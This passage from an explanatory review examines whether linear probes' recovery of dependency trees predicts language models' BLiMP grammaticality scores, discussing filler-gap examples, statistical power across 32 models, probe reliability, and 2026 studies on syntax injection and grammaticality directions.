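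In the filler-gap sets, a model can also track the dependency and still fail the pair. For example, "Marcus had remembered who some lady disliked" is grammatical, but replacing "who" with "that" makes it ungrammatical. Suppose a model gives "who" a probability of 1% after "remembered" and "that" 20%. After "disliked", it gives a full stop 30% in the "who" version and 2% in the "that" version. If the other words are equally likely in both, the grammatical sentence is less probable (0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 against 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004), and the model fails the pair. But the full stop was 15 times as likely in the "who" version, so the model did track that "disliked" already had its object.

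Warstadt and colleagues found a pattern that fits this example. The models they tested did badly when the correct sentence had the question word. They did much better in the matching sets where the correct sentence had "that", as expected if they had a general preference for "that".

Mistakes by the probe can also lower the match rate, because the two agreement sets contain the kind of distracting nouns that caused errors in the probes Diego-Simón and colleagues tested.

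### Comparing sentences within a model

For each model and each of the 67 sets, Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the probe's UUAS was higher on sentences from pairs the model got right than on sentences from pairs it got wrong. The difference was significant for at least five models in only 8 of the sets.

This comparison bears more directly on how a model uses syntax than the regressions do, because better overall training can't explain differences between sentences in the same model. But a non-significant difference does not show that the scores are the same. A model that is 99% accurate on a set of 1,000 pairs has only ten wrong pairs to compare with the 990 right ones, and UUAS can't vary much among sentences built from one template.

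### What the comparison between models can support

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recovering syntax with linear probes "does not at all predict targeted outcomes". They recommend tests such as BLiMP as the gold standard for a model's syntactic competence. They also argue that there is no need to ask whether models use what the probes find, since they found no correlation to explain.

This last step doesn't follow, because the correlation between probe accuracy and grammatical performance across models could be zero even if every model relied on its encoded syntax. Suppose every model encodes the subject of a verb well enough to choose the verb's form, and uses that encoding. The models might still differ in how well a probe recovers other links, such as those to prepositions, and these differences would not affect agreement. Interventions on individual models have changed their choice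 between singular and plural verbs.

The number of models also limits the result. The figures for the structural probe imply a correlation of about 0.28 with overall BLiMP accuracy, and a 95% confidence interval for the slope from about −0.04 to 0.30. At the top of that range, ten extra points of UUAS would correspond to three extra points on BLiMP, which is a lot when most of the models score between roughly 78% and 86%. With 32 models, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more often than detect it. Many of the models are also closely related, including four versions of GPT-2 and five of Llama, so they provide less evidence than 32 independent models would.

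A narrow range of scores makes a relationship harder to detect. Warstadt and colleagues found that four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, all scored within about a percentage point of 84%. Subject-verb agreement may no longer separate models well. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it only as a control because current models already handle it well. However, filler-gap accuracy ranged from about 70% to 90% and still showed no relationship, so a narrow range can't fully explain the lack of one.

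The probe scores may be an unreliable measure of how much syntax a model encodes. Across the 32 models, the structural and head-word probes had a rank correlation of only 0.52, although both were meant to recover the same trees. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because only the head-word probe has to predict the direction of links, but some probably reflects how well each probe fits each model. All three probes would also miss trees stored in a non-linear form.

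For these models and English test sentences, the share of a UD tree that a linear probe recovers does not usefully predict which model will score higher on BLiMP. To learn how well a model handles agreement, researchers should test it directly. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a particular model uses the syntax in its vectors.

### Replies and further evidence from 2026

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* interprets the weak correlation as a sign that probes and behavioural tests recover different aspects of syntax. Its own probes responded to clause differences that UD distances leave out. If models encode such differences and use them to judge sentences, a score based only on UD links would miss them.

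Within a single model, probe scores and BLiMP scores can rise together. Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, added a component that gave two models access to phrase trees from an automatic parser. BLiMP accuracy rose from 80.0% to 84.6% in Llama-3-8B and from 78.6% to 83.1% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Similar training without the trees raised it only to 80.7% and 80.9%. The trees also raised the structural probe's UUAS, mainly in the lower and upper layers. With random trees instead, Qwen's BLiMP accuracy fell to 74.4%, so the benefit depended on the trees being right.

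This shows that better access to syntax can improve both scores, an effect that the comparison between models could not detect. But the extra syntax came from a parser, so the experiment doesn't show that the original models used the trees that probes find in them.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, probed 25 models for grammaticality itself. Their simple probe subtracts the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from the average vector of grammatical ones to get a direction, θ. It labels a new sentence with vector *x* grammatical if θ·*x* is positive. The probe has no weights to adjust by repeated training, so it has less room to learn the task by itself.

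Li and Kim computed this direction from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. For each pair of sentences, they checked whether the grammatical one got the higher probe score, and compared the results with the usual test, which checks whether it got the higher probability. The probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in some of the larger ones. On some BLiMP sets the probe was more accurate in nearly every model, and on others probability was.

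Such a probe might only detect improbable sentences. To test this, Li and Kim built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should mislead a probe that relies on probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. The direction also seems to apply beyond BLiMP. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on BLiMP sentences were 99% accurate on a separate set of synthetic sentences in all six models tested.

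These results count against treating BLiMP scores as the gold standard. A model can encode the difference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence without giving the grammatical one a higher probability, so a low BLiMP score may underestimate what its vectors contain. But the results don't support the tree probes, because a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences may be unrelated to parse trees. Li and Kim say that nobody has yet established that link, and suggest checking whether probes fail to recover trees from the sentences that the direction classifies as ungrammatical.
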